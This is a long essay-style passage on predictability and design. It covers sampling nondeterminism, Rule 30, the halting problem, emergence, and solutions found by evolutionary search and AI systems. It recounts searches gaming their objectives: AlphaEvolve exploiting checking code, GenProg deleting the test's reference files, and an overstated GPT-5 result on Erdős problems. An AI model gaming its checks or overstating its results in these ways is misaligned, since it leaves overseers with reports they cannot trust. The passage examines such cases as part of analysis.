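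In his 1950 paper, Turing described a small program on the computer at Manchester that used 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to predict from these outputs what it would return for a number they had not yet tried. At two seconds each, recording the outputs for all 10^16 numbers of up to sixteen figures would take more than 600 million years.

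Turing was answering people who thought that humans could not be machines because nobody had found complete laws of human behaviour. He pointed out that if such laws could always be discovered, an observer should be able to work out a computer's program from its behaviour within a reasonable time, say a thousand years. The Manchester program suggested that this was not always possible. It followed a short, fixed list of instructions, but a stranger could watch it for a lifetime without finding out what they were. Turing could predict any reply by following the instructions himself, though some programs are hard to predict even for people who know everything about them.

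He also noted that you can't normally tell by watching a computer whether it has a random element, because a program that consults the successive digits of π instead of throwing a die will behave similarly. This matters for anyone who wants to infer something deep from a machine's apparent spontaneity.

### How a language model picks a word

A language model's probabilities for the next fragment of text start out as scores. If fragment i has score s_i, its probability is

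p_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T),

where e is about 2.718, the sum covers all the fragments, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only three candidate words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the middle column below, rounded to the nearest per cent.

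| Score | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 67% | 87% |
| 1 | 31% | 24% | 12% |
| 0 | 19% | 9% | 2% |

Lowering a language model's temperature favours the word that already has the highest score, and raising it gives the others more of a chance. Whoever runs the model can therefore adjust the odds without choosing a word, just as a wheel maker can raise the odds of red by painting more pockets red.

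To pick a word, the program draws a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below about 0.67 selects the first word, a draw from there to about 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. The small generator could supply these draws if we divided its numbers by 16. Starting from seed 7, it would give 0.44, 0.38, 0.06 and 0.5, which all select the first word, and then 0.69, which selects the second. Starting again from seed 7 with the same scores would produce the same words in the same order. In real text the scores change after each fragment, but fixing the seed still removes the variation that comes from the draw.

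At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the fragment with the highest score. There is no random draw, so the seed has no effect. One would expect the same question to produce the same answer every time.

### Variation at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment in which researchers sent a large language model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

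The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,010. A language model's scores come from a huge number of additions, and a different order may change their last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, a 2026 paper on this problem, notes that when the top two scores are very close, a change in the last digit can reverse their order.

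The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the system. To save time, a company's computers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how they split up the additions. A user can't see how busy the system is, so she can't tell which order her own request will get. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the more common explanation, that parts of the chip working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers point out that the process is deterministic, since exactly the same set of requests would produce exactly the same outputs, but each user has only part of that set.

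Rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some improvement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from results like these that exact repeatability is an engineering problem and not a fundamental limit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not solve this problem, because the seed controls only the draw.

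Tiny rounding differences can grow in much the same way as differences in a croupier's push. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes experiments that repeatedly fed a small model's output back into it. Each case was run twice from the same start, changing only the grouping into batches, which affects rounding. The two runs moved clearly apart in 190 of 192 chaotic cases, but stayed close together for all 1,500 steps in 182 of 192 cases that had settled into a repeating cycle. The effect of rounding therefore depends on whether the process magnifies or damps small differences.

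### Where the comparison with roulette fails

On a roulette wheel, red has a probability of 18/37 on every spin, whatever number came up last. A language model's odds change with every fragment and depend on what the preceding text means. Both continuations in the Feynman experiment were correct, since Queens is part of New York City. If the request had been about Marie Curie, a capable model would have given Warsaw a high score and Queens a very low one. It would probably do so even if the user had asked in French or called her "the woman who discovered radium", so the odds don't depend only on particular words. The model acquires these odds in training, and nobody enters them by hand.

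This difference remains when the system has no randomness. A wheel pushed exactly the same way every time would always give the same number. With the temperature at zero and the rounding under control, a language model gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. But it still gives different answers to different questions, and many of them are right, which a random draw can't explain because the model no longer makes one.

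## Can a fully known program be unpredictable?

A gambler at a roulette table lacks an exact measurement of the push, and a stranger watching Turing's Manchester program lacked its instructions. Suppose instead that an observer has the whole program and its exact input, and the program has no random element. She can find out what it will do at any step by running it that far, but it is harder to determine whether she could find out any sooner.

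### Rule 30

Rule 30 is a program for colouring the squares of a grid, one row at a time. If we write 1 for black and 0 for white, each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. From a single black cell in an endless white row, the first five rows are

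```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

with white cells on both sides. Take the middle cell of the third row. The three cells above it are all 1, so centre OR right is 1. Left is 1 as well, so the XOR gives 0.

Anyone could continue the Rule 30 pattern by hand with a pencil. The physicist Stephen Wolfram began studying the rule in the early 1980s. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) admits that he at first assumed such a simple rule must produce a simple pattern. The pattern has regular stripes on the left, but much of the rest looks random, including the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. For many years, Wolfram's company used a version of Rule 30 to generate random numbers in its software.

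The obvious way to find the nth cell of the centre column is to compute every row down to it. Each row is wider than the last, so the work grows roughly as n², and going ten times as deep takes about a hundred times the work.

### Computational irreducibility

Some very similar programs have a shortcut. Rule 150 sets each new cell to left XOR centre XOR right. Suppose we start it from one black cell, call that row 1, and want the colour of the cell next to the centre in row n. The cell is black if n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and white otherwise. A million is 2⁶ × 15,625, so its twenty-digit binary form ends in six zeros, and the cell in row 1,000,000 is white. We can work this out without computing the million rows.

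If p, q and r are the values of the three cells above, Rule 150 sets the new cell to the remainder when p + q + r is divided by 2. Rule 30 does the same with p + q + r + qr. Wolfram attributes all of Rule 30's complexity to the extra term, qr. Nobody has found a formula for Rule 30's centre column like the one for Rule 150.

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can significantly reduce the work needed to determine its behaviour. The definition allows modest savings. He expects that someone could use regularities in the Rule 30 pattern to find the nth centre cell with less than n² work, though in 2019 he knew of no method whose work grew as a lower power of n. He doubts that anyone could do it with work that grows more slowly than n.

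He "strongly suspects" that Rule 30 is irreducible, but he has not proved it. Such a proof is very hard to find because it must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Until the 1990s, for example, people assumed that the only way to get the nth digit of π was to compute all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute a distant binary digit without them. His method still takes at least about n steps, so it is not a formula like the one for Rule 150, but it shows that a long failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

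### What is known about the centre column

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column. Does it ever settle into a repeating sequence? Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? And does finding the nth cell always take work at least proportional to n?

The numerical evidence is consistent with a fair coin. Of the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white, a gap of 50,076. For a billion coin tosses, the standard deviation of the gap is about 31,600, so a fair coin would produce a gap at least this large roughly 11% of the time. Wolfram also reports that the column does not start repeating within those billion steps. But a column can look random for a long time and then become regular. He found a four-colour program whose centre column looks quite random for 251 steps and then keeps the same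 colour for at least a million more.

The best-known theorem is Erica Jen's, from 1986, which says that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. For neighbouring columns the proof is short. Rule 30 also works sideways, since

left = new cell XOR (centre OR right),

so two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left, which helps to determine the next one, and so on. Suppose that two neighbouring columns both repeat every p rows from row T onwards. Then every column to their left must do so too. The pattern spreads by only one cell per row, so a column far enough to the left is still white from row T to row T + p, and if it repeats it must stay white for ever. But the left edge of the pattern is always black, and it eventually crosses every column on that side. So the two columns can't both repeat. The argument needs two columns to get started, which is why it does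 not settle the question about the centre column alone.

Progress since then has been in special cases. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column ever becomes permanently one colour if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. It is still unknown whether a column could end up alternating between black and white, or repeating with any longer period. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) proves that the diagonals parallel to the two edges, which do become periodic, have periods that grow without limit towards the interior. Both papers are preprints, and both state that they do not settle the centre column's eventual behaviour.

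The second question has an easy answer for a different starting row. If a fair coin decides the colour of every cell in the first row, each later centre cell is black with probability one half. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) points out that this does not answer the question for a single black cell, which produces one particular sequence. The first prize question was still open in September 2026, and the other two seem to be unanswered as well. The irreducibility of Rule 30 is therefore a conjecture, and many attempts to settle it have failed.

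### The halting problem

The most famous proof about programs in general concerns whether a program will ever stop. Some programs finish, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. Turing proved a version of the following result in 1936.

1. Suppose there is a program H that can always tell. Given the text of any program P and any input, H outputs "stops" if P would eventually stop on that input and "runs on" if it would not.
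2. A program's text is just a string of symbols, so a program can take a program's text as input, even its own.
3. Using H, write a new program D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P would stop if it were given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs on", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs on", D stops. H is wrong either way.

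So H cannot exist. The argument is called diagonal because we can picture a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each entry records whether that program stops on that text. D does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from every row in at least one place. But if H existed, D would be a program and would have a row of its own.

D resembles the toy whose circuit lights the lamp the player did not choose. Withholding the prediction helped with the toy, but it doesn't help with D, because D contains a copy of the predictor and can compute the prediction itself.

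This argument might not apply to a predictor that only handles programs that are certain to stop. Suppose a program A always predicts correctly whether such a program will print 0 or 1. A predictor like this can exist, since it could simply run each program and see what it prints. But could it always predict the digit quickly?

Suppose a program A always correctly predicts whether a program that is certain to stop will print 0 or 1. Another program, C, takes the text of a program P and runs A for up to a million steps to predict what P would print if given its own text. If A answers in time, C prints the other digit. Otherwise, C prints 0. C is certain to stop, so A must be able to predict what it prints. But when C is given its own text, any prediction A makes within a million steps is wrong, because C prints the opposite. Since A is never wrong, it must need more than a million steps to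 predict what C will print, while C itself finishes in a million steps plus the few it needs to start the timer and print a digit.

The same argument works with any number in place of a million. So for any deadline we set, a predictor that is right about every program must sometimes run past it, on a program that finishes almost immediately after the deadline. We therefore cannot count on the predictor to answer usefully sooner than the program itself would.

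### What these theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that any particular program is unpredictable. We have just predicted that if A is always correct, the timer runs out and C prints 0. For any single program and input, some very short program gives the right answer about whether it stops, because either a program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs on" must be correct. It may be hard to know which. Turing's argument shows that no single method works for all programs.

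Wolfram makes a similar point about Rule 30. Some equally simple rules are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Questions about what these rules eventually do can therefore be undecidable, as in the halting problem. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal. Wolfram notes that even if it is, this would establish only that suitable starting rows exist. It would not establish anything about the pattern that starts from a single black cell, or about how long any particular result takes to compute.

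The theorems also concern the number of steps in a computation, not the time it takes. A faster machine can therefore run a program to the end while a slower one is still working on it. In 2019 Wolfram's desktop computer produced the first 100,000 centre cells of Rule 30 in under 0.4 seconds. A person colouring one cell a second would need about three centuries to fill in the pattern that far down. The computer could predict her result long before she finished, because irreducibility only requires that it do the computation too.

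Nonetheless, nobody has yet worked out whether certain fully known programs ever stop. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes work on eleven Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each has six internal states and two symbols, so its full instructions fit in a table of twelve entries. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Cambridge used an AI system to find rules that cover many steps of these machines at once, and checked the proofs with the program Lean. These rules are shortcuts of a sort, but the researchers still can't tell whether any of the eleven machines ever stops.

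### Weak emergence

Philosophers have used the lack of a shortcut to define emergence, in which a whole supposedly has something that goes beyond its parts. In stronger versions, the whole has causal powers that do not come from the parts acting together. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau called this "uncomfortably like magic" and proposed a more modest definition. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, "but only by simulation".

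His main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. The game uses a grid of living and dead cells, each with eight neighbours. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. An arrangement of five living cells called a glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. So anyone can predict, without running the game, that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will move a million cells in four million steps.

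The R pentomino, another arrangement of five cells, throws off debris and gliders in all directions. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it, and it settled down after 1,103 steps. The two patterns follow the same rule and start with the same number of cells, so neither "predictable" nor "unpredictable" describes the Game of Life as a whole.

Bedau meant his definition to describe the systems themselves, not our ignorance of them. He wrote that Laplace's imaginary intelligence would simulate the R pentomino much faster than we can, but would still have to simulate it. Some philosophers doubt that the definition describes more than our ignorance. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that a definition resting on what can and cannot be derived can only be about knowledge. Bedau would presumably reply that whether a short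 derivation exists is a mathematical fact, settled before anyone looks for one. That seems right, but it makes weak emergence a fact about derivations, and one could accept it without thinking that anything new had appeared in the grid.

A practical difficulty, which Bedau admits, is that he knew of no proof that the fate of the R pentomino could be derived only by simulation. He answered that such claims can have good empirical support without proof. That is true, but the irreducibility of Rule 30 has the same kind of support, and a clever discovery could overturn such claims.

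Others may find the definition too broad. A knife's ability to slice bread might count as weakly emergent from the motions of its molecules, but few people would call it emergent in any interesting sense. Bedau accepted this, saying that weak emergence is the rule rather than the exception and that scientists have to pick out the cases worth studying. He also accepted that weakly emergent features are predictable in principle, whereas earlier theories of emergence had denied that emergent features are. He added that some people would not call it a prediction if it can only be made by watching the process unfold step by step.

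Bedau's definition is rather vague about how much work a derivation must save before it stops being a simulation. A method that skipped every second step would hardly count as a shortcut, while the Rule 150 formula obviously does, and many cases are possible in between. Bedau mentions stricter and looser versions of the definition in a footnote. For judging what a designer can foresee, the amount of work that remains matters more than whether the method is called a simulation.

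### Missing data and missing shortcuts

Chaos also makes deterministic systems hard to predict, because small errors in measuring the starting state grow quickly. For example, we can take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten, drop the whole part, and repeat. From 0.7316… we get 0.316…, then 0.16…. We can skip straight to the exact result after a million steps by removing the first million decimal places of the original number. But if we have measured the original number to only six places, we know nothing about the result after six steps. The error grows tenfold with each step, so each extra digit of measurement lets us predict one more step.

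When Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, we know the starting row exactly but have no shortcut for working out later rows. Better instruments wouldn't help here, although they are the only thing that helps with the multiplying process. Wolfram stresses this difference in *A New Kind of Science*. He points out that simple rules can produce behaviour that looks random without any outside input, so we don't have to attribute it to tiny differences at the start or to quantum chance. He also thinks such processes explain the apparent freedom of human behaviour, which is a much larger claim.

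Bedau lists chaos as one source of weak emergence. But under his definition the observer knows the exact starting state, and so can predict the multiplying process without simulating it. Sensitivity to the starting state is therefore not enough for weak emergence, even if many chaotic systems can also be predicted only by simulation.

A system can be hard to predict both because its starting state is uncertain and because its later states have to be computed. Suppose two starting rows for Rule 30 differ only in one cell, 1,000 places to the left of the centre. Condrey shows that the difference moves one cell to the right at every step, so the centre cells are certain to differ after 1,000 steps. Someone who didn't know the colour of that distant cell could not predict the centre cell at that step, however much computing power she had. Even after learning the colour, she would still have to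 do the computation.

A designer can also use the sideways form of Rule 30 to specify results in advance. If she chooses the first thousand colours of the centre column and the right half of the starting row, she can work out which cells on the left will produce those colours. This takes extra work, but she has then specified an outcome as well as designed a process. Someone who starts from a single black cell has designed only the process. He knows the whole design, and his choice of rule and starting row determines the colour of every cell, but as far as anyone knows, he can learn a distant centre colour only by doing the long computation that leads to it or by asking someone who has done it.

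## Are solutions found by search designed?

Someone who runs Rule 30 may not care which colours turn up, but someone who writes a search program wants a solution. She can say what would count as one but doesn't yet know what it is. In Turing's digit puzzle, she knows only that the number must equal the square of the sum of its digits, and the program finds 81.

She did not design the number 81, which had this property long before anyone wrote programs. But the same kind of program can produce the shape of a table or the wiring of a circuit, and it is less clear whether she designed those.

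### The parts of a search

A search has a space of candidates, a way of generating them, an objective or a pass-or-fail test, and a rule for when to stop. In the puzzle, the candidates are the 149 whole numbers from 51 to 199. The program generates them by counting and stops at the first one that passes the test. The programmer chose all of these parts, and together they determine the answer.

They also determine how long the search takes. A program that counted down from 199 would reach 81 on its 119th try instead of its 31st. A program that tried only perfect squares, starting with 64, would reach it on its second try. One that drew numbers at random, without keeping track of earlier draws, would need 149 draws on average. Proudfoot notes that Turing recommended random draws as a shortcut. Turing had in mind problems with many solutions, where a program that counts may first have to search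 a huge block of numbers that contains none.

When several candidates pass, the order of the trials can decide which one the program returns. If the programmer widened the range to run from 0 to 200, then 0, 1 and 81 would all pass, and a program counting upwards would stop at 0. That answer meets the condition she wrote, though it is probably not the one she wanted.

Many problems have too many possible solutions to try them all, so programmers often use evolutionary algorithms instead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains how these work. The program scores a population of candidate solutions on an objective, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The programmer chooses the objective and how the changes are made, but not the changes themselves. She is in much the same position as a horse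 breeder, who decides which horses to mate but has to wait to see what the foal is like.

### Checkers, circuits and antennas

Samuel's checkers program of 1959 combined two searches. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach with a weighted sum,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆,

where each f measured some feature of the position and each w was its weight. To choose the weights, one copy of the program adjusted them while playing against another copy whose weights stayed fixed. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that contributed little. He kept the importance of being ahead in pieces fixed, to give the program a sense of direction. He had chosen the features, the method of adjustment and the overall direction, but not the final weights with which the program outplayed him.

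In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a search to choose the wiring of a circuit that had to tell a low tone from a high one without a clock to time them. He used a chip whose connections a computer can set. Describing each arrangement of the part he used took 1,800 bits, so there were 2^1800 candidates. Lehman and colleagues report that after 5,000 generations the circuit told the tones apart perfectly.

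The circuit worked only at laboratory temperatures, and it depended on quirks of that particular chip. Thompson disabled the parts that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit got worse. Those parts were apparently influencing the rest through some subtle electromagnetic effect. Thompson had chosen the 1,800 digits that the search could vary, but he scored each candidate by how a real chip behaved. The search could therefore use physical effects that he had never listed and that an engineer would normally try to keep out.

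NASA used an evolutionary search to shape an antenna for Space Technology 5, three small satellites that it launched in March 2006. Each candidate was a list of instructions for bending wire, such as "go forward this far" and "turn by this angle". A computer model estimated how well each antenna would perform, and the search favoured those that came closest to the mission's requirements. The result looked like a bent paper clip. In tests with two antennas mounted together, the evolved pair was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. When NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, the team revised the search and had a new antenna in about a month.

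### High scores for the wrong thing

Searches can also produce solutions that score well but are useless. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, scoring each on its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the search instead produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. To prevent this, Sims had to let the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

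Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with better scores for lower forces on the plane and pilot. His simulator couldn't store numbers above a certain size. A force above the limit could roll over to zero, like an old car's mileage counter, so a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft got a perfect score. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, to fix one that sorted numbers badly. They tested whether the output was in order, and GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. The empty list is the same sort of answer as 0 in the digit puzzle.

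No part of these searches had to look for a loophole, because a search keeps whatever scores highest, and it is easier to produce a creature that falls than one that walks. The collection can't show how often this happens, because its organisers chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising. They think that a gap between what people meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common way such searches surprise their users.

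An odd solution can still be a good one. Another team wanted a six-legged robot to have ways of walking after an injury, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk with all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In both this case and Sims's, the program kept a candidate because it scored highly, and it could not distinguish success from failure. This gait counts as a solution and Sims's result as a mistake only because of what the researchers wanted.

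### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a five-game match of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone so far from where a professional would normally play that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's networks to predict the moves of strong human players. That network gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would play move 37. AlphaGo used such probabilities to decide which moves to examine, but it then explored how the game might continue and estimated its chances of winning. Those estimates were high enough to outweigh the low starting probability.

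The figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore measures how unusual the move would have been for a human, not how unlikely AlphaGo was to play it. Someone with a second copy of the program and enough computers would have had a good chance of predicting the move. In the fourth game, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had assigned about the same probability, and he won that game.

DeepMind's engineers had not thought of move 37, but they had built AlphaGo to win, and the move helped it win. Samuel, who denied that machines have a will, would presumably have called the move a means to the programmers' end.

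### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searches for computer programs. A language model generates candidates by changing earlier programs, and an ordinary program scores them. Random changes usually break a program, but a language model can produce changes that make sense, so fewer trials are wasted. People chose to use the model, and they write the objective for each problem, but they don't write the changes.

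In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 grids of numbers with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Since a 4 × 4 grid is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 grids, multiplying two of them by applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the formulas.

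Another result concerns how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in eleven dimensions. The best known arrangement had 592, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. To check it, a computer only has to confirm that none of the 175,528 pairs of spheres overlap.

Other objectives are easier to get wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve with colleagues, wrote that it was very good at finding exploits in their checking code. In one problem they wanted points with certain distances exactly equal, but their code accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many of the points so close together that the code could no longer tell the distances apart.

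### The mathematics of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI also said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model.

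People may not have chosen all of the problems either. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

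Every step of a proof must follow from what came before. Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the steps. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that roughly 42% of the main results had a Lean version in October, but warns that a sound check can still fail to certify the claim it supposedly supports. Lean can confirm that code proves the theorem stated in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this is the theorem in the paper.

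A test often does not check what people assume it checks. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a post from the Xena project's blog about Lean, on 290 of OpenAI's theorems that come with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. According to the post, OpenAI never claimed that it did, and may have published before some of the code was complete. So there is no reason to suspect a trick. But a reader who assumed that Lean had confirmed those papers would be relying on a test of something else, like a programmer who trusted GenProg's empty list.

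Many of the results still have no independent confirmation, and checkers have found errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a wrong sign a day after publishing them, and it revised fourteen others. Infobae reports that outside experts found the error, but according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after the proofs were revised. Sutherland expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, and worries most about those without a Lean proof.

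Later in October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem. But according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language.

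Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several checking programs, and predicts that mathematicians will spend months studying how the proof works. In both cases people had good evidence that a proof was correct well before they understood it.

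### Who designed the solution?

Some solutions found by search had already been worked out by people. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing research, which the person who keeps a list of Erdős's problems had missed. The solutions were the work of the mathematicians who did that research. Cases are harder when nobody had the solution before the search.

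One view is that a solution found by search is designed if it meets a criterion that people designed. This seems right for the tables that Peter Bentley evolved in the 1990s. According to Lehman and colleagues, his objectives rewarded tables that had a flat top, stayed stable under a load and were light enough to carry. One of the tables was built and was still in use nearly two decades later. Most of the qualities that make it a good table are ones Bentley asked for.

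But a hiker who asks a shop for a waterproof tent weighing less than two kilos has not designed the tent she buys. Sims's falling towers are a more serious problem for this view. They met the criterion he wrote, average speed, so if meeting a written criterion is enough, he designed them just as Bentley designed the table. A defender could reply that the result must meet the criterion Sims had in mind, which the towers did not. But then writing an objective and finding something that satisfies it is no longer enough to make the result designed.

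Engineers sometimes use search for very small jobs, and what it finds then seems to be part of their design. Suppose an engineer draws a footbridge in detail but leaves the thickness of one beam to a program, which tries every millimetre from 10 upwards until the beam passes a load test. She could have got the same thickness by solving an equation, and it would be strange to say that she designed the whole bridge except for that thickness. This example counts against the view that people design only the search and never what it finds. On that view, the towers cause no difficulty, because Sims designed only a procedure, and the towers came out of it much as a number comes out of a roulette wheel.

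It's more plausible that design comes in degrees, depending on how far people foresaw the result, controlled it and understood it. The engineer had a good idea of how thick the beam would be, could alter it by changing the load, and knew why it would hold. NASA's team could not have drawn their antenna beforehand, but they could get a different one when the orbit changed. Thompson foresaw almost nothing about how his circuit would work, and could not fully explain it even afterwards. His control was limited too, because the circuit stopped working when the room was too warm or too cold.

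The towers show that more foresight, control or understanding does not always make a result more designed. Sims did not foresee the towers, and he had no control over them until he changed the test. Once he watched one fall, he could understand exactly how it got its score, but this did not make the tower any more his design. Understanding that comes after the search seems to matter only if somebody uses it to decide what to do with the result.

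The search for the antenna produced a description of an antenna, which NASA's engineers then studied, tested and chose to build. They had therefore specified the exact shape before anyone bent the wire, although nobody had specified it when the search began. The antenna on the satellite was designed in a fairly ordinary sense, even though a program came up with the shape. Nobody chose the falling towers in this way. On this account, an exploit becomes part of somebody's design only if they accept it, and people who accept a result they don't understand, as the physicists did with the Yang-Mills proof, have designed less of it than people who understand what they accept.

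Some candidates have effects before anyone can accept or reject them. In another experiment with GenProg, the objective compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, before the researchers looked at it, and the test gave every program full marks because there was nothing left to compare.

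## Is a trained neural network designed?

Training a neural network is also a search, in which each candidate is a complete set of values for the network's adjustable numbers. NASA's engineers could study a description of their antenna before they built it, but the developers of a large network get a list of billions of numbers and can learn almost nothing about what the network will do by reading the list.

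### What people choose and what training sets

The developers of a language model choose its architecture, which covers the number of layers, the connections between them and the calculation each one performs. They also choose the text it learns from and the objective. In the first stage of training, the objective is usually a low average error in predicting text. If the model gives the correct next fragment a probability of p, its error on that fragment is

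−ln p,

which is 0 when p = 1 and about 1.39 when p = 0.25. Later stages have other objectives. Developers may train the model to imitate sample answers, to produce answers that people rate highly, or to complete tasks whose results a program can check. Some companies also write down how they want the model to behave, and use the document in training.

Nobody chooses the network's numbers one by one, and because those numbers determine how it gets from a question to an answer, nobody chooses its methods either. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes how researchers studying networks that process pictures found a part that responded to cars. It became active when other parts detected wheels lower in the picture. People had chosen the pictures and the objective, but no one had written a rule about where a car's wheels are. Anthropic later identified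 more than 30 million such features in one of its language models, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

### Why the choices leave behaviour open

Suppose a program has to find a function that passes through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The function x does, and so does x². But at 2 they give different answers, 2 and 4. In fact

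x + k·x(x − 1)

passes through both points whatever k is, because the added term is zero at 0 and at 1. At 2 it gives 2 + 2k, which can be any number at all. A third point would fix k, but then we could add any multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2), and the same trick works however many points we have.

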